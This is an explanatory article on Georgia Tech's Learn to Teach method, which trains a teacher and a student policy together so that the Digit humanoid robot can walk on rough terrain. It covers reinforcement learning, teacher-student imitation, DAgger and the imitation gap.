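# Learn to Teach: Georgia Tech's method for training a humanoid robot to walk on sand, gravel and wet grass

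## What did Georgia Tech show, and how do robots learn to walk in simulation?

Learn to Teach, or L2T, is a method for training a controller, the software that makes a robot walk. Feiyang Wu, a doctoral student in machine learning at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed it with Ye Zhao, Anqi Wu and colleagues, and they tested it on Digit, a full-size humanoid robot made by Agility Robotics. In *Learn to Teach*, Wu, Nal and colleagues (2025) trained a single controller entirely in simulation and put it on the robot with no further training. Digit then walked over sand, gravel, wet grass, slopes, low stairs and a whiteboard strewn with poppy seeds, although the controller received no camera or depth-sensor data about the ground. Training took about half the simulated experience that the standard method needs.

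The training did not include sand or rain-soaked grass. Wu told Georgia Tech's College of Engineering that the controller "looked not terrible, but not great" in simulation, and that the team had doubted whether it would cope with rough ground outdoors.

L2T is most fairly compared with the walking robots of early 2025, because the work is older than much of its publicity. Wu posted a first preprint in February 2024, with different experiments, and in March 2025 Wu and colleagues rewrote it around the humanoid and gave it a new title. The journal *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters* accepted the paper on 12 July 2025, and Ernst (2025) described the work for the university that November in *LIDAR Lab-mates Moving Humanoid Robots Closer to Adaptability in the Real World*. Wu then gave a talk at ICRA, the field's main conference, which ran in Vienna from 1 to 5 June 2026, according to IEEE's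 *About ICRA 2026*. Georgia Tech's *GT @ ICRA 2026* lists the talk for 3 June, in the session on humanoid robots, and IEEE's conference programme (2026) gives the same time and room for that session. Stewart (2026) announced the work for the university in *Researchers Create Faster, Cheaper Way to Teach a Humanoid Robot to Walk* on 16 July 2026, a year after the journal accepted the paper.

### Learning by trial and error

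Wu's team trained a policy, a neural network that turns what the robot Digit senses into its next movement command. The policy outputs a target position for each of Digit's twenty motorised joints fifty times a second, and a simple conventional controller calculates the motor torques needed to reach those positions.

The policy network learns to walk by trial and error, through reinforcement learning. At the start its commands are close to random, and the simulated robot falls over. After every time step, the network receives a numerical score called the reward. For a walking robot, the reward typically goes up when the body moves at the commanded speed, down when a foot slides, and down sharply when the robot falls. The designers choose what to score, and training finds movements that score well without anyone programming the walking motion.

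In the usual notation, the robot and its surroundings are in a state $s_t$ at time step $t$, the policy picks an action $a_t$, the reward is $r(s_t, a_t)$, and physics (or the simulator) produces the next state. This set-up goes by the name of a Markov decision process. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

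The discount factor $\gamma$, a number slightly below 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away (two seconds, at Digit's rate) counts 37% as much as the same reward now. The sum over future steps matters because mistakes in walking tend to show up late. A robot that places a foot too far inward loses no reward at that instant, but it falls half a second later.

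Most current methods therefore train a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. The critic estimates how much reward will follow from a given situation, and is needed only during training. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) is the standard algorithm of this kind, and Wu's team used a PPO-style update. PPO runs the current policy for a while, records what happened, and compares the result of each action with the critic's estimate. It then makes actions that turned out better than expected more probable, and the others less so. It also limits how far one round of data can move the policy, because one lucky batch could otherwise ruin a gait that took hours to learn. With a typical limit of 20%, if an action's probability was 0.10, an update gains nothing by raising it above 0.12.

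Standard PPO then discards the batch and collects a new one, because the old records came from a policy that has since changed. It therefore needs a lot of data. Researchers measure this data in samples, where one sample is one recorded time step, and the training curves for Digit run to several hundred million samples.

Robots are trained in simulation mainly because collecting enough data on a real one would take too long. At fifty samples a second, a hundred million samples would take 23 days of nonstop walking, and the robot would keep falling early in training. Wu and colleagues used Isaac Lab, a simulator that runs on graphics processors and can simulate thousands of robots at once. They used 4,096 training environments. A simulated robot also doesn't break, and the simulator can stand it up again instantly after a fall.

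### From the simulator to the ground

The drawback of learning to walk in simulation is that the simulator is slightly inaccurate. Real motors respond with delays that it leaves out, the real robot weighs a little more or less than the simulated one, and the real floor is slicker. A policy can come to depend on details of the simulator, much as someone who has only driven one car comes to depend on how its brakes respond.

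More accurate physics might help, but it would make training too slow. As Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, an algorithm that needs millions of time steps can't use a simulator that takes seconds to compute each one. Robotics simulators of the time couldn't model mud, snow or thick vegetation, and Lee's team trained only on rigid ground.

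Researchers instead vary the simulator, a technique called domain randomisation. Each simulated robot gets somewhat different physics, such as more or less friction, a heavier body, a shove from the side or noise on the sensors. A policy that stays upright across the whole range is more likely to work on a real floor, which will hopefully fall within that range. Lee and colleagues combined randomisation with a learned model of their robot's motors and found that the two were still not enough on rough terrain. Randomisation also requires many more samples, because the policy has to learn to walk under many different conditions. Wu and colleagues give this as the starting point for their own work.

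So far, the policy has picked its action from the full state $s_t$. A robot like Digit, walking without cameras, gets only an observation $o_t$, which contains its joint angles and speeds, its tilt and its estimated velocity, all with some error. The observation doesn't include the friction of the grass or the height of the next step, so the decision process is now partially observable. Two situations that require different movements can produce the same reading. For example, a foot in mid-air gives the same joint angles whether it is about to land on concrete or on ice.

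Cameras and laser scanners are of limited help because they don't measure friction or softness reliably, and snow or tall grass hides the surface from them. Memory helps more, because a slip changes the joint readings, and a policy that takes in the last second or two of readings can respond to it.

Lee's team measured how much memory helps a simulated four-legged robot. They trained controllers with memories ranging from a single time step (20 milliseconds) to a hundred steps (two seconds). Memory length made little difference on an even slope but mattered a lot at a step in the ground. There, the controllers with short memories failed mostly when the hind legs reached the step, because their memory no longer included the front legs' collision with it. In another test, a steady sideways force of 50 newtons acted on the robot for five seconds, and the controller with the longest memory drifted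 35.5% less than the one with the shortest. Digit's policy also has a memory, a recurrent network that carries information from one time step to the next.

### A teacher with the answers

Memory makes learning harder, though. The network has to learn to identify the kind of ground from its readings while also learning to walk on it, and its only feedback is a score that stays low as long as the robot keeps falling.

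A simulator offers a way around this because it stores everything the robot can't sense, such as the exact shape of the terrain and the friction under each foot. Roboticists call this privileged information. A policy that receives it can learn quickly but is useless on a real robot, where the information isn't available. However, a second policy can learn by copying the first.

The idea in this form comes from self-driving cars. In *Learning by Cheating*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated car to drive through a town using a single forward-facing camera. They first trained a "privileged agent" that received an overhead map showing the lanes, the traffic lights and every nearby vehicle and pedestrian. It learned by imitating about four hours of driving by a hand-built autopilot. They then trained a second network to reproduce the agent's choices using only the camera image,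 the car's speed and a navigation command such as "turn left". Researchers later called the first network the teacher and the second the student.

Chen and colleagues admitted that it seems odd for two rounds of imitation to be easier than one, since imitating an expert from camera images was known to be hard. Part of their explanation is that learning to drive from a camera combines two tasks, learning to see and learning to act. The teacher is given information about its surroundings directly, so it only has to learn to act. The student then has a competent teacher to copy and mostly has to learn to see.

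A teacher network also helps the student learn to recover from mistakes, in walking as in driving. Recordings of good driving contain almost nothing about what to do when the car is halfway onto the pavement. A student that learns from recordings alone will sooner or later drift into such a position and have no example to follow. A trained teacher network can supply an action for any position, so the student drives, badly at first, and the teacher's output shows the right action at every point. This procedure, called DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), is older than Chen's paper. With it, the camera-only student completed every task in the original benchmark of the CARLA driving simulator, which no earlier system had done. On a harder benchmark, it beat the previous best by 18 percentage points in dense traffic.

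A year later Lee and colleagues, at ETH Zurich and Intel, applied the scheme to ANYmal, a four-legged robot. (Vladlen Koltun of Intel worked on both papers.) Their one large change was to train the teacher by reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate an expert, so they needed no recordings of good walking. In addition to the robot's own readings, the teacher received the ground height at nine points around each foot, the contact forces, the friction and any outside push. One part of the network condensed this privileged information into a short list of numbers, and another part turned those numbers and the readings into an action.

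The student had only the robot's own readings, over a stretch of time. Its training minimised the sum of two squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = (\bar{a}_t - a_t)^2 + (\bar{l}_t - l_t)^2$$

Here $\bar{a}_t$ is the teacher's action and $a_t$ the student's, while $\bar{l}_t$ is the teacher's condensed description of the ground and $l_t$ is the student's estimate of that description from memory. The second term trains the student to infer the terrain as well as copy the movement. As with the cars, the student controlled the movement during this stage and the teacher corrected it.

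To test whether the teacher was necessary, Lee's team trained a student network directly, using the teacher's reward and settings but no privileged information. The network could not walk on a slope or get over a step, and the length of its training runs indicated that it never properly learned to balance. A network of identical design did learn to walk when it had a teacher to copy. The team repeated the training five times from different random starts, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The team attributes the failure to a learning signal that was too sparse.

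That is strong evidence that a teacher helps, but weaker evidence that one is necessary. Lee and colleagues used one robot and one learning algorithm (TRPO, a forerunner of PPO), and trained for what they considered a reasonable amount of time. The network in the comparison also had a memory of only 0.4 seconds, while the controller they put on the robot had two seconds. A different network or a longer run might have succeeded without a teacher.

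The taught policy's performance on real ground explains why so many groups took up the method. ANYmal trotted through mud, snow, running water and loose rubble, none of which had been in the simulator. It carried a 10-kilogram load, more than a fifth of its own weight, over steps of up to 13.4 centimetres, although it had never trained with a load. In an underground robotics contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, the controller drove two of the robots through four one-hour missions without a failure. The controller was still blind, so the robot would walk off a cliff if the operator commanded it to, as Lee and colleagues wrote.

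They also tested whether the student had worked out anything about the ground. They froze the policy and trained a separate network to reconstruct the privileged information from the policy's internal signals. When a front foot struck a step, the reconstructed height of the ground ahead rose, and so did its uncertainty. The student could evidently infer some of what the teacher was given directly from what it sensed through its legs. L2T tries to deal with how much a student can't infer this way and how that affects the student.

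### Wu's two complaints

By the time Wu's team began working on Digit, researchers usually trained legged robots in two stages, finishing the teacher before starting the student. Wu compares this to a professor mastering a field before teaching it, and sees two problems with the approach.

Training the teacher and student in sequence is slow because the student can't begin until the teacher is an expert, and the graphics processors cost money the whole time.

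The standard procedure is also wasteful. Wu told Georgia Tech that "you're wasting a lot of information that's been gathered by the teacher". The teacher works through an enormous number of samples as it becomes an expert, but the procedure uses them only to train the teacher and then has to generate new ones for the student.

This second complaint fits walking robots better than it fits the cars that the idea came from. Chen and colleagues started training their student on the same drives that had trained the teacher, and then had it collect its own. They reported that this made training faster and left the final accuracy about the same. But those drives were recordings of a competent autopilot, so they were good examples throughout. When a teacher learns by reinforcement learning, much of the data it produces is bad walking from when it was still learning, and it is less obvious how a student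 could use that.

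## How can a teacher and a student be trained at the same time?

A half-trained teacher's records are useful to a student because of the situations in them. When a simulated Digit stumbles on a stair, the action that caused the stumble is a bad example, but the simulator has recorded the exact position the robot was in. A slightly better teacher can work out what to do from there, and the student can learn that action instead of the recorded one.

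In Learn to Teach (L2T), the teacher and the student both improve a little in every round of training, using the same records, so the student's training can start before the teacher is an expert.

### One record for both networks

The physics in the simulator is the same whichever network is learning from it. If Digit's foot lands on the edge of a stair, the robot tips by an amount that depends on its mass, its speed and the friction. Sensor noise affects only the readings of that motion. The simulator also always has the exact state behind a noisy reading. Wu and colleagues gave these two facts as the intuition behind the first version of their method.

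They therefore store each time step once, as six items:

$$(s, o, a, r, s', o')$$

Here $s$ is the true state and $o$ is the student's view at the same instant. The action is $a$, the reward is $r$, and $s'$ and $o'$ are the state and the student's view one step later. The simulator makes $o$ from $s$ by leaving out everything the real robot can't measure and adding noise to the sensor readings, following the rule $o = s + \alpha\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is random noise and $\alpha$ sets its size. This takes very little computation compared with simulating the robot's movement. It also works when mass or friction varies from one simulated robot to the next, because $s$ and $o$ in each record describe the same robot.

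The format is older than L2T. Pinto, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Asymmetric Actor Critic for Image-Based Robot Learning*, stored the same six items, plus a goal, when they trained a robot arm in simulation to pick up and push blocks. Their critic learned from the full state and their policy from camera images. Their only policy gathered its own experience. L2T adds a second policy that also receives the full state, chooses most of the actions, and provides answers for the student to copy.

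### One round of the loop

Each round starts with collecting experience. With the settings in the March 2025 preprint, each of the 4,096 simulated robots takes 12 time steps, or about a quarter of a second of walking. This produces 49,152 records, equivalent to 16 minutes of walking by one robot. The teacher chooses most of the actions, and the student's share rises from zero to a fifth during training. All the records go into a shared store, the replay buffer.

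In one such record, with invented numbers, a simulated Digit is walking downstairs at 0.50 metres per second, and the ground under its raised left foot is 10 centimetres lower than before. All of this is in $s$. The student's view, $o$, contains a speed of 0.46 metres per second and nothing about the drop. The teacher commands the supporting right knee to bend to 0.40 radians (23 degrees) and sends targets to the other 19 motorised joints. The left foot lands safely, and the reward is 0.8.

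The critic learns from this record first. Its estimate for an action assumes that the teacher will choose everything that comes after, and a correct estimate satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^{\pi_t}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi_t}(s',a')\right]$$

The subscript $t$ stands for "teacher" and the subscript $s$ for "student". The value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the slightly discounted value of the teacher's next action. PPO usually works with a simpler quantity, $V(s)$, the value of a situation $s$ averaged over the actions the policy might take. Suppose the critic valued the situation before the step at 20.0 and the one after it at 21.0. Given the recorded reward of 0.8, the first value should have been $0.8 + 0.99 \times 21.0$, or about 21.6. The critic's estimate was about 1.6 too low, so training raises it.

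That surplus of 1.6 also indicates that the knee bend went better than expected. In practice, the calculation includes the surpluses from later steps too, each weighted about 6% less than the one before.

The teacher's policy comes next. Wu and colleagues write its update as a step of policy mirror descent:

$$\pi_t^{k+1} = \arg\min_{p_t}\left[-\beta\,\langle Q^{\pi_t}(s,\cdot),\, p_t(\cdot|s)\rangle + \mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_t^{k}\,\|\,p_t\right)\right]$$

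The formula describes a search for a new policy $p_t$ to replace the current one, $\pi_t^k$, in round $k$. The term in angle brackets is the critic's estimate of the average value of the new policy's actions. It has a minus sign because the search minimises the whole expression, and higher value is better. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. So the teacher should shift towards actions that the critic rates highly, but not too far from its current behaviour.

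The step size $\beta$ controls how far the teacher shifts toward actions that the critic rates higher. Suppose that the teacher chooses between two actions with equal probability, and that the critic's estimates of their values are 1 and 0. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula raises the probability of the better action from 50% to 52%. With $\beta = 1$ it becomes 71%, and with $\beta = 10$ it becomes 95%. A large step helps if the critic's estimates are accurate, but early in training they are often wrong.

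Lan (2021), in *Policy Mirror Descent for Reinforcement Learning*, proved that methods of this kind converge quickly to the best possible policy under certain mathematical conditions. The proof doesn't guarantee much about Digit, because Wu's team replaced the exact update with an approximate one, in the style of PPO. Standard PPO maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\left(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\,A\right)\right]$$

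where $A$ is the surplus and $\rho$ is the action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one. In the example $A$ is 1.6, so the update makes that knee bend more probable, up to the 20% limit. The clipping does roughly the job of the KL term. Li, Xie and Lu (2025), in *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability*, class PPO as a member of the mirror descent family. They developed a close relative of L2T, in which a "guider" with privileged information and a "learner" without it train together.

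Then the student learns from the same record. It takes in $o$ and outputs a knee target of, say, 0.25 radians. The teacher takes in $s$ and, having just been through an update, now outputs 0.42. The student's loss is the squared difference:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IL}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,o\sim D}\left\|\,p_s(\cdot|o) - \pi_t(\cdot|s)\,\right\|^2$$

$D$ is the buffer and $p_s$ is the new student policy. For this knee the squared error is $(0.25 - 0.42)^2$, or about 0.029, and the other joints add their errors to the total. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average total over many records. The next time the student gets similar readings, it will bend the knee a little more.

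This loss uses only $s$ and $o$, not the recorded action of 0.40 or the reward. The record would have been just as usable if the robot had fallen, provided that the current teacher could output a good action for that situation.

Early in training, the teacher's answers are poor as well, so the student copies bad walking and has to unlearn it later. That wastes some computation but no simulated experience, since those records were needed to train the teacher anyway.

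Copying is also easier than learning by trial and error. A reward is a single number for a whole movement, so it doesn't indicate which joint was wrong or in which direction. The imitation loss gives the student a target for each of the twenty joints at every step. Li and colleagues point out that the estimates reinforcement learning relies on are noisy, especially when the policy can't observe everything, so they use reinforcement learning to train the teacher, which has the privileged information, and train the student mostly by imitation.

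The loop then repeats with the updated networks. The preprint lists five passes over the data in batches of 256, which makes 960 small adjustments per round if the batches consist of single records. It also lists 500 million samples in total and about 6,100 rounds. At 49,152 samples per round, that many rounds would produce only about 300 million samples, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

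It's also unclear how long the team keeps old records. The published algorithm adds to the buffer in every round and never removes anything, but the five passes over short runs of experience look like ordinary PPO, which normally discards a batch after use. Old records are less of a problem for the student's update than for the teacher's. The current teacher can give the student an up-to-date answer for a record of any age, but the teacher's own PPO-style calculation becomes unreliable when the records come from a very different policy.

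### Other ways to train the student

Wu and colleagues also considered replacing the squared error with a KL divergence:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KL}} = \mathbb{E}_{s,o\sim D}\;\mathrm{KL}\left(p_s(\cdot|o)\,\|\,\pi_t(\cdot|s)\right)$$

The difference comes from the randomness in the policies. During training, a policy of this kind typically outputs a bell curve for each joint, with a mean $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, and draws the actual command from it. For two such curves,

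$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_s} + \frac{\sigma_s^2 + (\mu_s - \mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

When the two spreads are equal and fixed, the KL loss reduces to the squared error between the means, divided by a constant. Otherwise it also trains the student to match the teacher's spread, and it penalises errors more heavily where the teacher's spread is small. For example, with equal spreads, missing the teacher's mean by 0.1 radians gives a loss of 0.5 if the spread is 0.1 radians and 0.02 if the spread is 0.5 radians. That could be useful on a robot where some joints need far more accuracy than others. Wu and colleagues chose the squared error for Digit, and their published comparison of losses doesn't include the KL version.

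The other option doesn't involve copying. It trains the student on the critic's judgement, as Pinto and colleagues did with their robot arm:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Asym}} = -\beta\,\langle Q^{\pi_t}(s,\cdot),\, p_s(\cdot|o)\rangle + \mathrm{KL}\left(p_s\,\|\,\pi_s\right)$$

This closely resembles the teacher's update, except that the policy now depends on $o$ while the critic still receives $s$, which is why it is called "asymmetric". On the stairs, the critic's input includes the drop but the student's doesn't. If the critic assigns a higher value to a deeper knee bend, the update shifts the student's policy towards it, and the KL term keeps the new policy close to the previous one.

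Adding this loss to the imitation loss didn't help. Wu and colleagues trained one student on imitation alone and another on the sum of the two losses. The imitation-only student reached slightly harder terrain, and the other levelled off sooner. The team conjectures that the imitation loss alone leaves the student slightly more room to explore. This is plausible, since the added loss pushes the student towards the actions the critic rates highest, which may make its behaviour less varied. How varied its actions are can also affect what both networks learn, because the student chooses some of the actions. But the published comparison only covers the terrain the two students reached, not how varied their actions were, so it doesn't test the conjecture directly.

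Another possible explanation is that the critic is poorly suited to evaluating the student. I find this at least as plausible, but it is equally untested.

Its estimates assume that the teacher will choose all later actions. A long stride down the stairs may be good for a policy that is given the position of the next stair but bad for one that isn't. Wu and colleagues make a similar objection to a rival method, in which a critic with privileged information can reward actions that have no apparent value to the student.

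In their 2024 preprint, Wu and colleagues found that the sum of the two losses worked slightly better than either one alone, the opposite of their later result on Digit. Li and colleagues found that adding a reinforcement learning loss to their learner's training improved its performance on simulated bodies with noisy sensors and no speed readings. They give this loss more weight when the learner falls behind the guider, and almost none when it keeps up. If that is right, a student that can already follow its teacher closely has little to gain from the extra loss. The difference on Digit was small in any case, and imitation alone is simpler.

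### Why only the student has a memory

The teacher's policy is a plain network with three layers of 512, 256 and 128 units, and it carries nothing over from one step to the next. The student has the same three layers, preceded by its recurrent network, an LSTM (long short-term memory) with 128 units. The student takes in 94 numbers at each step, so these sizes imply that it has roughly 350,000 adjustable weights, which is tiny by current standards.

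The teacher doesn't need a memory because the simulator gives it the full state, including the shape of the ground. When the current state is completely known, earlier states don't help predict what will happen next. Mathematicians call this the Markov property, and Wu and colleagues cite it as their reason for the simpler design.

The student's readings don't have this property, so it needs earlier readings as well. Its input also includes its previous command, so the network can compare the command with the resulting movement. If the command was to straighten a knee and the knee stopped halfway, the foot has probably hit something.

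An LSTM stores such clues in a list of numbers $c$, which it updates at every time step $\tau$:

$$c_\tau = f_\tau \odot c_{\tau-1} + i_\tau \odot g_\tau$$

The new information is $g$, and $i$ controls how much of it to add. The "forget gate" $f$, between 0 and 1, controls how much of each old number to keep. $\odot$ means multiplying the lists item by item. If $f$ stays at 0.98, about 36% of a clue remains after fifty time steps, or one second of walking. At 0.5, almost nothing remains after ten. The network learns to set these gates during training, so nobody has to decide in advance how long Digit should remember a slip.

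The student's memory complicates training both networks on the same records. The teacher can learn from records in any order, but the student has to process consecutive observations for its memory to be useful, so the shared buffer has to preserve their order.

Other groups let the two policies share a network. In *CTS* (2024), Wang, Luo and colleagues trained a teacher and a student concurrently by reinforcement learning, using samples from both, and reported up to 20% less error in following speed commands than with two-stage training. Wu and colleagues describe CTS as a single policy network with separate encoders that prepare the teacher's and student's inputs. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (2026) also trains a teacher and a student together with a shared action network. Its student learns to recover the privileged features from a history of its own readings.

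Sharing weights saves the student from learning the walking movements separately, but one set of weights then has to suit two policies with different information. L2T avoids that conflict by using separate networks, and its student maps readings directly to actions, without explicitly estimating the terrain first. *SleepWalking* (2026), a paper on walking without cameras, describes such an estimate as a possible weakness of some one-stage methods. It also warns that copying can restrict a student to the behaviour its teacher demonstrates, which applies to L2T too.

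### The 2024 version

In the February 2024 preprint, only the teacher controlled the simulated robot, and the student learned entirely from the experience the teacher collected. Wu and colleagues said the name came from the teacher, which "learns how to teach the student", although nothing the student did could affect the teacher. The 2025 version changed this by letting the student choose some of the actions.

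The teacher's learning algorithm also differed. One variant used Soft Actor-Critic, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. It can learn from old records many times, so a growing replay buffer suited it better than it suits PPO. The student in that version generally had no memory. The preprint dealt mainly with noisy sensors, and the team found that a simple network without recurrence worked well enough.

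Another variant used inverse reinforcement learning instead of a hand-written reward. This method tries to infer a reward that would explain recordings of expert behaviour. Training alternates between improving the teacher under the estimated reward and adjusting that reward so that the expert's behaviour scores higher than the teacher's. The accepted 2025 paper mentions this only as a possible extension.

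Wu's team first hoped to estimate a separate reward for the student in the same way, but this didn't work well. The records showed only where the teacher's actions led, and noise in the observations made the problem worse. The team went back to having the student copy the teacher or learn from its critic. They also raised the student's sensor noise gradually from zero during training, which helped keep learning stable.

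## Why does a student fail to copy a teacher that sees more, and does mixing their actions help?

The imitation loss that trains L2T's student measures how closely its actions match the teacher's, not how well it walks. A closer match doesn't always mean better walking when the right action depends on information that only the teacher receives. Wu and colleagues give the example of a stair edge. The teacher has a map of the ground around the robot, so it can stride down confidently. The student can't tell whether it has reached the edge, so it should move more cautiously, but the loss trains it to copy the teacher's stride.

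### Two right answers and a wrong average

Suppose, with invented numbers, that Digit's foot is 20 centimetres long and the policy chooses only how far ahead to place the middle of the foot. Half the time, the edge of the stair is 25 centimetres ahead, and the teacher steps 40 centimetres, landing on the lower stair. The other half, the edge is 35 centimetres ahead, and the teacher steps 20 centimetres, stopping short of it. The student gets the same readings in both cases, so it has to step the same distance.

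The squared error is smallest at 30 centimetres, the average of the teacher's two answers. That puts the foot across the edge in both cases. In one, the heel catches on the upper stair, and in the other, the toes hang over the drop.

A step of 10 centimetres would be safe in both cases, but its average squared error is $(30^2 + 10^2)/2 = 500$, while the error of the 30-centimetre step is only 100. Training therefore moves the student away from the safe step. More data won't help, because the bad 30-centimetre step minimises the average squared error.

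Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved the general result. A student that imitates as well as possible ends up with

$$\pi^{\mathrm{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi_t(s) \mid o\right]$$

which is the teacher's policy averaged over all the states that could have produced the observation $o$. The difference between this average and the teacher's own policy is the imitation gap. Weihs and colleagues average probabilities, so their student would choose the long step half the time and the short step half the time. On these stairs it would still land across the edge in half of its attempts.

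One of their examples has four doors. The first gives a reward of 1 but needs a long code. Of the other three, one gives a reward of 2 and two give −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always opens the door that gives 2. A student that copies it opens one of the three at random and gets −0.67 on average, when it could have learned the code and got 1.

Weihs and colleagues also trained students with a fixed range of vision to copy teachers with the same range or a longer one in a simulated grid, 25 times for each pairing. Students did almost as well as possible when the ranges matched, and much worse when the teacher could see even slightly further. But the largest differences in range weren't always the most harmful.

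For a walking robot, $o$ can include earlier readings, which narrows the gap between what the student and the teacher know. If Digit's last step landed lower than expected, the next one probably will too. But some facts don't affect the readings until it is too late to react. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) says the student then needs either more sensors or a response that works whatever the hidden fact is, like the 10-centimetre step.

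### When small errors add up

Even a student with all the information it needs can fail if it learns only from recordings, because one mistake leads to others, as with the self-driving cars. Digit makes 500 decisions in a ten-second walk. A student that copies the teacher with one mistake per thousand decisions would average one mistake every two walks if its mistakes didn't lead to others.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) put the worst case at $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes in $T$ steps, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate on the teacher's recordings. For the ten-second walk, that is 250 mistakes, or half of all decisions.

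Their remedy was DAgger, the procedure that the self-driving researchers used. In each round $i$, a mixture of the expert and the student controls the movement:

$$\pi_i = \beta_i\,\pi^* + (1-\beta_i)\,\hat{\pi}_i$$

Here $\pi^*$ is the expert, $\hat{\pi}_i$ is the current student and $\beta_i$ is the expert's share of the control. Whichever of them acts, the algorithm records what the expert would have done, and the student then trains on all the records so far. The expert's share usually starts at 1, and the proof requires its average over the rounds to approach zero. If the expert can recover from a mistake within a few steps, then with enough rounds the extra cost grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

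Ross and colleagues tested this on a racing game with a track that floats in space. A student trained only on a human's laps kept falling off, no matter how many laps it trained on, because the laps were nearly identical. With DAgger, it stopped falling off after 15 rounds of one lap each.

DAgger doesn't supply missing information. A student that practises at the edge of the stairs still gets 40 centimetres as the answer in one case and 20 in the other. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, tested how much this matters. In one task, an agent had to reach a corner of a grid, and only the teacher knew which corner. The teacher always succeeded, while students succeeded 24% of the time with plain copying and 38% with DAgger. In a second task, students could see only the squares in front of them, and succeeded 12% and 15% of the time. With the teacher's information, students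 trained by either method matched the teacher or came close. Most of the failure therefore came from the missing information, at least in tasks designed to have a large information gap.

Accumulated errors also matter on Digit. When Wu and colleagues trained a student in the conventional two stages for comparison, they got a reasonable result only with DAgger.

### One decision in five

L2T also lets the student control the simulated robot some of the time. At every time step, a random draw decides which network acts:

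$$a = \begin{cases} \text{a sample from } \pi_s(\cdot|o) & \text{with probability } \alpha_{\mathrm{mix}} \\ \text{a sample from } \pi_t(\cdot|s) & \text{with probability } 1-\alpha_{\mathrm{mix}} \end{cases}$$

The mixing coefficient $\alpha_{\mathrm{mix}}$ rises linearly from 0 at the start of training to 0.2 at the end, when the student makes about ten of the fifty decisions each second. Over the whole of training, the student makes about 50 million of the 500 million decisions.

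The student's decisions are scattered because a separate random draw picks the teacher or the student each time. Even at the end of training, the student controls the robot for an average of 1.25 decisions at a time, or 25 milliseconds. The chance that it makes any given five consecutive decisions is then $0.2^5$, or one in 3,125. A run of ten, which lasts a fifth of a second, should happen about five times in all 500 million samples. The gait that Wu's team set for Digit takes 0.68 seconds for a left and a right step, or 17 decisions per step, so the student will almost certainly never take a whole step by itself during training.

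L2T differs greatly from DAgger. The teacher's share of the actions averages 90% and never falls below 80%, so the DAgger proof by Ross and colleagues doesn't cover L2T. The student mostly practises on the teacher's walk with small disturbances. After the student acts, the teacher usually takes over again a fiftieth of a second later, so one error hardly has time to lead to the next.

Yet the finished student does walk on its own, so it must have learned to recover. Two likely sources are the random pushes in the simulator and the teacher's stumbling early in training, which both put the robot into awkward positions. The published experiments don't separate their effects from that of mixing.

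Other recent methods give the student much more control. In *Locomotion with Online Awareness of Dynamics for Precision Footholds* (2026), the probability of using the teacher's action falls linearly from one to zero. In *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction* (2025), the student is gradually assigned more of the simulated environments and can then control a robot for long stretches. *SOLO* (2026), a paper on how fragile students are during long walks, explains that matching the teacher one step at a time ignores the situations that the student's own actions lead to, which is a reason to give the student more control.

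### What the teacher learns from the student

In DAgger the expert is fixed, but L2T's teacher trains on the student's steps along with its own. Near the stairs, a bold stride may leave no room for error. If the student then makes a poor decision and the robot falls, the lost reward counts against the stride. The teacher should therefore learn to favor movements that still work when a clumsier policy makes some of the decisions. Wu told Georgia Tech that the imitation gap "can be very sinister" and that "the hope is" that the student's data leads to better instruction.

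When the student chooses only 20% of the actions, this pressure is fairly weak. The teacher still chooses four in five and can use its map of the ground to recover from the student's mistakes, so it never has to find a way of walking that works without the map.

Warrington, Lavington and colleagues had already trained an expert on mixed runs in *Robust Asymmetric Learning in POMDPs* (2020), so this part of L2T is new only compared with DAgger. In one of their tests, an agent had to get past a frozen lake with a patch of weak ice. The expert knew where the patch was, crossed the lake safely and scored 10.66. A student that copied it also went straight across, but without knowing where the patch was, and averaged −26.6. Walking around the lake would have scored 4. With their method, A2D, the expert changed its route and the student learned to go around.

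A2D reduces the expert's share of control to zero. The difference between the expert's and student's policies grew at first, then fell towards zero as the expert's share disappeared. Warrington and colleagues explain that the expert is then forced to maximise the student's reward. L2T stops raising the student's share at 20%, so if they are right, it gets only part of this benefit.

### Are the student's actions valid data for PPO?

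Training the teacher on the student's actions also violates PPO's assumption that the policy it is updating chose the actions in the batch. In L2T, the student chose up to a fifth of them. Wu and colleagues argue that if the two policies stay close, the teacher could have chosen any of the student's actions, with a lower but positive probability, so they can treat those actions as the teacher's own.

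Positive probability is too weak a condition. If the teacher draws its actions from a bell curve, any action would qualify, because the curve never reaches zero. The condition should depend on how often the teacher would choose such an action, which falls very quickly as the two policies' means move apart, because Digit has twenty motorised joints. If both policies have the same spread and their means differ by a fifth of that spread in every joint, a typical student action is about two-thirds as probable under the teacher's policy as under the student's. If the means differ by one full spread in every joint, it is about 22,000 times less probable under the teacher's policy.

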